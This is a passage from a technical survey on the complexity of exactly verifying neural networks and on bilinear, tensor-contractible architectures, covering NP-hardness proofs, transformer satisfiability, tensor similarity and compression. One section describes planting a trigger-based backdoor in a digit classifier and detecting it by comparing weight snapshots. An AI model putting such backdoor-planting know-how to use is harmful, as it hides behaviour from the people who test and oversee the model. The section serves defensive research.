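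Hashberg has released a related logic solver, *TensorSat* (hashberg-io), which uses hyper-optimised tensor contraction. Its code repository contains a working draft of a companion paper. PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, lists two releases of the solver, dated 16 February and 13 March 2025. The company and the subject suggest a connection with the ARIA project, but neither ARIA nor the software's description on PyPI mentions one. The description also gives no test results for neural networks.

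## Judging in advance whether an exact answer is affordable

An exact verifier or counter can run for a day and then time out, so it helps to estimate beforehand whether it can answer a query in the time available. Complexity theory provides part of that estimate. It describes how fast the required computation grows with problem size, usually for the hardest problems of each size, and identifies network features that keep the growth slow.

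### NP-complete, #P-hard and fixed-parameter tractable

An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a formula with three variables per clause. The evidence is a satisfying assignment, which is easy to check even though it may be hard to find.

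A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but as of late 2026 nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us count the satisfying assignments of any Boolean formula in polynomial time. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero. Counting can also be harder. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide satisfiability for formulas with two variables per clause, but counting their satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

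A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · nᶜ steps, where n is the problem's size and c does not depend on k. The number of steps may grow exponentially in k, but only polynomially in n. Verifying a ReLU network is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable ReLUs, because a verifier can try all 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive states and solve a linear program for each. At a millisecond per linear program, this takes 17 minutes for 20 unstable ReLUs and 35 years for 40.

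### Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published a proof that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of that proof (*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, 2022).

One half shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits these might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs have negative inputs. With the list fixed, the network is linear, and solving a linear program shows whether a counterexample with this pattern exists. In the two-input network, suppose that both ReLUs have nonnegative inputs and that we are looking for y > 2.5. Then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2 on the square,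 so this pattern contains no counterexample. Linear programming theory also provides the missing limit on the number of digits.

This evidence exists only if the property fails. Using the same method to show that a property holds would require ruling out every pattern.

The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, by turning any formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. If s is the number of true literals in a clause, meaning variables or negated variables, the clause becomes

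1 − ReLU(1 − s).

The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 0 if s = 0, and 1 if s is 1, 2 or 3. For the clause (a or not b or c), s = a + (1 − b) + c, so the expression is 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). It equals 0 only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which is the only one of the eight assignments that makes the clause false. If the values of all m clauses add up to m, the formula is true.

The difficulty is that the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, no assignment satisfies all four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b), but at a = b = ½ every clause has s = 1 and therefore the value 1.

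Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this excludes nothing. At x = ½, for instance, both terms are 0, which meets the requirement. Their replacement is equivalent to the expression

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

It equals x up to x = ½ and 1 − x after that, so it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring it to be 0 forces x to be 0 or 1.

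A single output can combine both conditions. Let y be the sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses, plus the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. No term can be negative, so y = 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The property "y > 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. For the four contradictory clauses, y never falls below 1. A verifier that decided every such query in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

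This network has only one hidden layer and one output, and Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for networks of this shape. The query is also about local robustness, since the inputs form a box with centre (½, …, ½) and radius ½, and the two class scores are y and 0. In another version of the proof, the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. A network with few layers, a single output or simple weights can therefore still be hard to verify in the worst case.

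### Approximating and counting are hard too

It can also be hard to guarantee an approximate answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the smallest change to an input that alters its classification, adding up the changes to all coordinates. Suppose that the true smallest change is r₀ and that a verifier certifies a smaller distance r as safe. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every network with n neurons that r₀/r is at most

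(1 − o(1)) ln n,

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. If the limit applied exactly at that size, any fast algorithm would certify only about a ninth of the true distance on some networks. The proof translates the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element, into a network. It does not cover the more common measure of robustness, the largest change in any one coordinate.

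Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard. Any such approximation would show whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to decide. CROWN avoids this obstacle because its upper bound is always valid but is not guaranteed to be close to the maximum.

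Baluta and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-hard even for binarized networks. They turn any formula into a network and a property so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one counted input. Marzari and colleagues used the translation from Katz and colleagues to obtain a similar result for general networks whose inputs have a fixed number of decimals. With the repaired translation, the clause (a or not b or c) gives y = 0 at exactly seven inputs, which are its satisfying assignments.

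Approximate counting is hard for a similar reason. An estimate within a fixed factor of the true count is zero only when the count is zero, so it also shows whether a violation exists. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can provide such estimates with high probability for every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. Their tool NPAQ provides these estimates, but it relies on a logic solver that may take exponential time.

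### Transformers

A transformer encoder reads a whole sequence of symbols and returns one output, such as "accept" or "reject". *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether an encoder accepts at least one input. Many verification queries have this form. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only inputs in which every key is followed by a value, one looks for an accepted input that breaks the rule.

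If the input can have any length, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every encoder. The proof uses tiles. Given a finite set of tiles and rules about which may be neighbours, no algorithm can always decide whether some triangle, of whatever size, has a valid tiling with a prescribed first and last tile. Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle row by row as a sequence of symbols and build an encoder that checks it:

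1. Two layers calculate each symbol's row and column from its position in the sequence.
2. Three attention heads look up the previous symbol, the next symbol and the symbol below.
3. Small ReLU networks check the neighbour rules, and a final layer combines the results.

The encoder accepts exactly the valid tilings, so an algorithm that decided whether it accepts anything would solve the tiling problem.

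The result depends on several idealisations. The encoder uses hardmax attention, which considers only the highest-scoring positions, whereas language models normally use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result holds for softmax. Real models also limit input length and the number of bits per number. The table shows how such assumptions change the difficulty. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory.

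| Assumptions about the encoder | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any input |
|---|---|
| Hardmax, exact numbers, any input length | Undecidable |
| Hardmax, bits per number grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Input length at most n, problem size measured by n itself | NP-complete |
| Input length at most n, problem size measured by the digits of n | NEXPTIME-complete |
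| Fixed number of bits, softmax or hardmax, position codes that repeat | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed number of bits, each position attends to exactly one other, with masking | EXPSPACE-complete |

The two results for limited length cover classes of encoders that include the hardmax encoders of the first row. The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). Masking means that a position can attend only to earlier positions or only to later ones. The paper shows that a small masked transformer can count up to a doubly exponential number, such as 2 to the power of 2ᴺ. The shortest input it accepts can therefore be doubly exponentially long, so even writing down a counterexample may be impossible.

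*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with relative position codes can carry out any computation if they write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. So no algorithm can always decide whether such a model will ever finish and accept a given input. This again assumes that the text can grow without limit.

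The undecidability, NEXPTIME-hardness and EXPSPACE-completeness results do not depend on P ≠ NP. Theorists have proved that the NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. However, a deployed model with a fixed maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so every query about a single answer is decidable in principle. A model with 50,000 possible symbols has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 symbols.

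### Features that make exact answers cheaper

When a parameter k is small in practice, fixed-parameter tractability is a much better guarantee than XP, which requires only that the running time be polynomial for each fixed k and lets the exponent grow with k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a fixed-parameter algorithm that takes 2ᵏn² steps needs about a billion, while an XP algorithm that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰.

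Marzouk and colleagues used these classes to describe exact SHAP values for binarized networks, which they compute by turning the network into a tensor train.

- Limiting the depth alone does not help. The problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.
- If the width W is fixed, the problem is in XP, so the time is polynomial but the power depends on W.
- If both the width and the counting threshold R are small, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

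The last two results follow from the factor Rᵂ in the running time. Unless R is bounded, it can grow with a neuron's number of inputs, so fixing the width alone gives only XP. Binarization also matters. Marzouk and colleagues note that computing exact SHAP values is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs if its weights can be arbitrary.

For ReLU networks, the number of inputs plays a similar role. A ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a line if there are two inputs, or along a plane if there are three. With two inputs, 100 such lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of cases. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this:

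1. List the regions created by the first layer. Within each, the layer's output is linear.
2. Cut each region again along the lines where the next layer's ReLUs switch, and continue through all the hidden layers.
3. Solve a linear program in each final region.

Computing an exact answer for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n ReLUs takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial factor. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs has at most about 25 million linear regions. With five inputs, that limit rises to about 6 × 10¹⁵.

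This puts verification in XP when the number of layers is fixed and d is the parameter. Froese and colleagues showed that it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour, all joined to one another. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node of that colour. The proof assigns numbers to the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, a sum of 10 can only mean 2 and 8, so the network can detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains such a group of nodes, and at least 1 lower if it does not. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore provide one for this graph problem, and theorists think none exists.

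A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify exactly if it is deep. Froese and colleagues proved that, if depth is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output. The distance expression from the 3-SAT proof shows how depth creates complexity. Doubling it gives 2x − 2ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function ten times in a row produces 1,024 straight pieces with two ReLUs per layer. Depth adds less difficulty in narrow binarized networks because a layer of width W can pass on at most 2ᵂ different patterns.

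Low dimension helps more with some other questions. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, for a single ReLU layer, deciding whether two different inputs can give the same output is fixed-parameter tractable in d. Froese and colleagues found that this advantage, too, probably disappears with more layers.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses low input dimension to rule out many combinations of cases when one fails. In a network with one hidden layer, each case restricts the input to one side of a line or plane. By a theorem in geometry, if no point in d dimensions satisfies all the restrictions, then some d + 1 of them already conflict. A solver can then exclude every combination that contains those d + 1. For shallow networks with a fixed number of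 inputs, Li and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with network size, but each round still involves a search over combinations that may be hard.

### From the worst case to real networks

If P ≠ NP, the NP-completeness of exact verification means that no algorithm is fast on every network. But trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode difficult formulas, so NP-completeness does not imply that exact verification of real networks is hopeless, although people often infer this. Conversely, even a proof that P = NP might have little practical effect if the resulting algorithm took, say, n¹⁰⁰ steps.

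Each ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the estimate for listing the regions is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Yet three tools in the 2026 competition solved every query within two minutes. By 2017, Katz and colleagues had already observed that Reluplex never needed a chain of splits nearly as long as the number of ReLUs and could discard large parts of the search.

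Logic solvers also often succeed on NP-complete problems. NPAQ, which calls such a solver repeatedly, finished nearly all of its counting formulas, although the general problem is #P-hard. Approximation can also work well, as on small networks, where Weng and colleagues' fast methods certified distances within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as Reluplex.

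There is also evidence that proof time grows steeply. The table shows how many seconds Reluplex took to prove local robustness on one ACAS Xu network at three of the input points that Katz and colleagues tested.

| Input point | Radius 0.025 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.075 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 285 | 1,167 | 5,880 |
| 3 | 53 | 99 | 436 | 863 |
| 5 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

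Doubling the radius from 0.025 to 0.05 multiplied the time by 2 to 6, and doubling the radius again multiplied the time by 9 to 21. With five inputs, each doubling makes the volume of the box 32 times as large, so the time grew more slowly than the volume. These 2017 measurements show how the time grows with the radius, not with the size of the network.

Exact counting scaled worse with the number of inputs, and Marzari and colleagues' counter already failed at five. In Kaulen's test, widening a CIFAR-10 classifier more than doubled the timeouts at one radius and made no difference at the other. A wider network also has different weights after training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size.

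Benchmarks suggest that exact verification is often feasible for networks far beyond what the worst-case formulas would allow, but success on most queries does not guarantee success on the next one. It is also little reassurance when a network comes from someone who wants verification to fail, because they can rewrite the network to make its ReLUs unstable without changing its outputs.

A short trial is usually more informative than a worst-case formula. β-CROWN's queries on CIFAR-10 tended to finish quickly or not at all, so running a random sample of the intended queries for a minute each should give a fair idea of how many will remain undecided.

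### What to check before starting

Some exact methods can be ruled out without running them. The table lists the quantities to check and example sizes at which each method becomes impractical on an ordinary machine. These limits are rough, and exceeding one rules out only the method in that row.

| Quantity | How to find it | Method it can exclude | Example of an impractical size |
|---|---|---|---|
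| Unstable ReLUs | Run CROWN once over the query's input box | Solving a linear program for every combination of cases | 40 unstable ReLUs, or about 10¹² linear programs |
| Input dimension and depth | Count the inputs that the property allows to vary, and the hidden layers | Listing all linear regions | Five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, or up to 6 × 10¹⁵ regions |
| Input dimension | As above | Exact counting for a ReLU network by splitting the input box | Five inputs and 64 ReLUs, unfinished after 24 hours in the 2023 test |
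| Width W and threshold R of a binarized network | Rewrite each neuron as "at least R inputs agree" | Exact counting with a joint counter | W = 20 and R = 5, or more than 700 terabytes |
| Treewidth of the formula | Search for a good contraction order, without contracting | Exact counting by tensor contraction without slicing | Treewidth 40, or about 9 terabytes for one tensor |
| Maximum input length of a transformer | Read it from the model's specification | Any method that must always give an answer, for the undecidable classes | No maximum length |

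## Choosing a network whose tensors can be contracted

Certified training keeps a network's ReLUs and adjusts the weights to improve the bounds. A developer who has not yet trained the network can instead avoid ReLUs altogether by choosing a multilinear network, which multiplies linear functions of its input, so its output is a polynomial. Tensor contraction can compute some properties of such polynomials exactly from the weights, such as the average similarity of two networks. It generally cannot compute the largest output over a set of inputs, which is what most verification queries are about.

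### The bilinear layer

The basic building block is the bilinear layer,

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)).

L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Appending a constant 1 to x lets the layer produce linear terms and constants too.

For example, if L is the row (1, 0), R is the row (0, 1) and D is the number 1, the layer computes x₁x₂. Multiplying out any bilinear layer gives, for output k,

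Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Aₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ.

A is a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and one for each of the two copies of the input. It describes the layer's function completely, whereas contracting the weights of a ReLU network leaves out the ReLUs.

The example has a single output, so A is just a matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Other weights can give the same function. If L and R both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and D is (¼, −¼), the layer computes

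¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂,

but its matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The two matrices differ because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, so only the sum of their coefficients matters. Symmetrising a matrix, which means averaging it with its transpose, removes this freedom and turns the first matrix into the second. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

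A symmetric matrix Q also splits into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares, Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)². The two-square formula above is this decomposition for x₁x₂, whose eigenvalues are ½ and −½. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) decomposes a classifier of handwritten digits in this way. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered its accuracy by about 0.01%. The paper also uses the eigenvectors, which are computed from the weights alone, to construct images that fool the classifier.

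### Stacked layers form a tree

A second bilinear layer takes two copies of the first layer's output, and each of these depends on two copies of the input. Two layers therefore use four copies of the input, three use eight, and ℓ use 2^ℓ, which is also the highest possible degree of the output polynomial.

Writing this polynomial as a single tensor would require one index per copy of the input. For three layers that each take 256 values and a constant, the tensor would have 257⁸ entries per output, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The layers need only about 400,000 numbers, if each stores L and R and the next layer absorbs D. Their small tensors form a tree with the output at the root and the copies of the input at the leaves. All tensors on one level are identical, so the program stores only one per layer. Many calculations can work through the tree without building the full tensor.

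Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, call such stacks χ-nets.

### Bilinear attention

Transformers also use attention, which lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. Standard attention scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a "query" from one and a "key" from the other. Softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of "values" from the other positions.

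Softmax is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention therefore drops it, computes two scores per pair with separate queries and keys, and multiplies them:

(XᵀQ₁ᵀK₁X) ⊙ (XᵀQ₂ᵀK₂X).

X has one column per position, and the Q and K matrices contain the weights for queries and keys. The layer multiplies two scores to get the attention weight of each earlier word. If the scores are 2 and 3 for one word and −1 and 4 for another, the words get attention weights of 6 and −4. Each score is quadratic in the input, so the product of two scores has degree 4. Multiplying by the values, which are linear in the input, makes the layer a polynomial of degree 5.

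### Comparing two networks layer by layer

The inner product of two tensors A and B, written ⟨A, B⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the tensors' lengths gives a score between −1 and 1:

⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩).

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to whole multilinear networks and calls it tensor similarity. It equals 1 exactly when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. If both tensors are fully symmetrised, this is equivalent to one network's function being a positive multiple of the other's, in which case both networks give the highest score to the same class on every input.

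A recursion computes the inner product without building the full tensors. It updates a matrix G, which compares every value in one layer of network A with every value in the same layer of network B. G starts as the identity matrix, and each layer changes it as follows:

1. Compute the four products L_A G L_Bᵀ, R_A G R_Bᵀ, L_A G R_Bᵀ and R_A G L_Bᵀ.
2. Multiply the first two entry by entry, do the same with the last two, and add the results. The last two account for swapping the copies of the input, as symmetrising does.
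3. Multiply by D_A on the left and D_Bᵀ on the right to get the new G.

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the inner product, up to a constant that cancels in the score.

The two versions of x₁x₂ can serve as networks A and B. The first two products are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, −1). The other pair gives the same, so the sum is (2, −2), and step 3 gives 2 · ¼ + 2 · ¼ = 1. Comparing each network with itself also gives 1, so the score is 1. The raw weights cannot be compared entry by entry, because one network has one hidden neuron and the other has two.

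For deeper networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a lower score does not prove that they differ. Symmetrising the full tensor would require building it, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and squares it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and multiplies them. Both compute the same function, but the recursion gives a score of 0.

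The score is also related to average behaviour. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the average product of the outputs of two bilinear layers without constants is

2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) tr(B),

where A and B are the symmetrised matrices and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Using this expression in place of the inner product turns the score into the similarity of the two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, computed without sampling any.

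### Detecting a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so tests on ordinary inputs usually miss it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in a digit classifier with a single bilinear layer, trained on photographs of house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

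The comparison is between versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor training. The separation in the table is the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods, so a higher number means a clearer change.

| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
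| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no images and pointed to the affected class, but it needs an earlier version of the network that the user trusts, so it would not help a buyer who receives only the finished network. It also does not distinguish an attack from ordinary retraining. In another experiment, the score for digit 9 changed just as visibly when the researchers removed the nines from the training data and later put them back.

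The largest network in the study is a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens (word pieces) from The Pile, a large collection of text. Across 101 saved versions, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while the other measures mostly separated only the earliest versions from the rest. This shows that the calculation works on a small language model. The backdoor test is stronger evidence that tensor similarity detects real changes, because nobody has independently established where the training phases begin and end.

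### Truncating a χ-net

Dooms and colleagues used a similar calculation to shrink a three-layer χ-net that classifies house-number digits with about 85% accuracy. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Going from input to output, rewrite each layer's tensor so that its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and move the remaining factor into the next layer. The network's function stays the same.
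2. Going back from output to input, calculate how much each direction in each connection between layers contributes to the full tensor.
3. Delete the directions that contribute least.

The algorithm could delete about 70% of the dimensions without loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Analysing each layer on its own would have missed most of this redundancy. That analysis gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions for each of the four connections, while analysing the whole network gave between 2 and 13.

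The method changes the full tensor by at most a fraction ε of its norm if each cut removes at most a share ε²/(2^(ℓ+1) − 1) of the squared norm at its connection. For three layers (ℓ = 3) and ε = 10%, each cut may remove about 0.07%. Dooms and colleagues left a bound on the classification loss to future work, so the unchanged accuracy was measured in tests but is not guaranteed.

### From averages to the worst case

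A score near 1 can hide a large change at particular inputs. Consider a bilinear layer with 10,000 inputs that computes

f(x) = 0.01(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀₀₀²).

The original layer's largest output on inputs of length at most 1 is 0.01. Adding 0.1x₁² raises the output at (1, 0, …, 0) to 0.11, but the similarity between the old and new layers is still 0.995, and the Gaussian version of the score is even closer to 1. The change in output on the unit ball is at most the length of the difference between the two tensors, but here that length is 0.1, ten times the original maximum output. In a deep network, the corresponding limit also grows with the length of the input raised to the power 2^ℓ.

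The average can also be over the wrong inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks on nine input distributions and checked how well tensor similarity matched the similarity of actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions but only 0.61 for the other, in which the last input was always −10. Many weights had no effect on the outputs for that distribution but still counted towards the similarity score.

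For a single bilinear layer, the true maximum over a ball is easy to find. Each output, and each difference between two class scores, has the form xᵀQx. Its maximum over the unit ball is the largest eigenvalue of Q, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. For example, the maximum of x₁x₂ on the unit disc is ½, at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2. Centring the ball on a particular image adds linear terms, but the problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

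Maximizing over the boxes used for local robustness is harder, even with one layer. For example, a layer can take an input between −1 and 1 for each node of a graph and sum (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 over all edges. The maximum occurs at a corner of the box, where each edge contributes 1 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Finding it means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard max-cut problem.

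With more layers, the ball becomes hard too. The counterpart of the largest eigenvalue for a third-order tensor is its spectral norm, the largest value of

Σ aᵢⱼₖ xᵢ yⱼ zₖ

over all vectors x, y and z of length 1. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, proved that computing it is NP-hard, even for symmetric tensors. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate it to within any relative error ε in time polynomial in the tensor's size and 1/ε. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (2022) gives the general boundary: maximising a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree over a sphere is NP-hard once that degree exceeds two.

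This problem already arises with two bilinear layers. If the first layer's tensor is symmetric in all three indices and the second layer sums the squares of the first layer's outputs, the network's maximum over the unit ball is the square of the tensor's spectral norm. Hillar and Lim also showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a degree-4 polynomial is ever negative. The difference between two class scores in a two-layer network is a degree-4 polynomial, so it can be just as hard to decide whether one class always scores at least as high as another.

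Contraction works for averages because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term can be averaged separately. Maxima do not add up in this way, because the input that maximises one term usually does not maximise the others.

### Branch and bound for polynomial networks

A verifier for these networks therefore has to fall back on bounds and splitting. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, built one for networks that multiply linear functions of the input. To find a lower limit for a polynomial g on a box with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, it adds the term

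α Σᵢ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

This term is never positive inside the box, so the sum never exceeds g. If α is large enough, the sum is also convex, so any local minimum is global and a simple descent finds it. For g = x₁x₂ on the square from −1 to 1, α = ½ is enough. The sum is then ½(x₁ + x₂)² − 1, whose minimum, −1, is also the minimum of g. In general the lower bound is looser, and the verifier splits the box.

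The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that the method proved robust. DeepT-Fast is an earlier method whose bounds track some dependencies between values.

| Network | Radius | Accuracy | Interval bounds | DeepT-Fast | Convex bounds with splitting | Attack ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, degree 4 | 0.026 | 98.6 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
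| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 2/255 | 62.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |

Interval bounds proved nothing, partly because they ignore dependencies here too. They give −1 as the lower limit of x₁ · x₁, although a square is never negative. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the proofs and the attack ceiling grew from 2 to 14 percentage points when the degree rose from 2 to 4. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that their method does not scale to high degrees, and a stack of five bilinear layers can have degree 32.

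### Accuracy and size

Replacing only the ReLU layers of a transformer seems to do little harm. Many current language models use SwiGLU layers, which differ from bilinear layers only in applying a smooth nonlinear function to one of the two factors. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers reached the same loss (prediction error) as SwiGLU ones in the same training time, and a slightly worse loss with the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues estimated that the bilinear ones need about 6% more data to reach the same loss. Their χ-nets were slightly less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth on the house-number images.

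| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Replacing softmax attention is a bigger change. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters with different combinations of layers. The fully bilinear version needed about 4% more data than the standard one to reach the same loss. Riggs's overall estimate is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better, because bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, the comparison did not account for the optimised code that made softmax attention faster, and the bilinear versions did much worse in earlier runs with smaller models. Bilinear attention is also less expressive, because the rank of its matrix of attention weights cannot exceed the square of the number of dimensions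 per attention head.

These models were not entirely multilinear either. Riggs normalised the queries and keys, which does not fit into a tensor network, so exact contraction does not apply to every part of the models. These models, which supply the performance evidence, also have about 170 times as many parameters as the largest one in the tensor-similarity experiments.

### Converting an existing network

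A developer who already has an ordinary network may be able to convert part of it by fine-tuning. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, to make its SwiGLU layers bilinear. This took relatively little data, but the model kept its softmax attention. Fine-tuning also changes the function, so a result about the new model does not apply to the old one.

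Companies also use tensor networks to compress models. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orús, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which rearranges each weight matrix into a tensor with more indices, splits that tensor into a tensor train, and drops the smallest components. This leaves the activation functions unchanged, so a compressed ReLU network is still a ReLU network, with the same obstacles to exact verification.

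A property proved for the compressed network may not hold for the original either. In the two-input ReLU network, W₁ has two equally large components, one for each row. Keeping only the first leaves y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which never exceeds 1 + x₂ on the square. The original network violates this bound at (1, −1), where 1 + x₂ is 0 and y is 2.

A proof does carry over if the two networks' outputs differ by at most a known amount on every input in X. If the correct class leads by at least 0.5 in the compressed network, and no score differs by more than 0.2 between the networks, the lead in the original is at least 0.1. But proving this 0.2 bound is itself a verification query involving both networks at once. The usual check on compression, measuring the compressed model's accuracy on test data, does not prove the bound.

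## Shortening a proof by using an explanation of the network

A simplified version of a network can shorten a proof about the original if the proof also accounts for the difference between the two. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) obtains the simplified version from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm the network carries out. The paper uses the simplified version to prove lower bounds on the original network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

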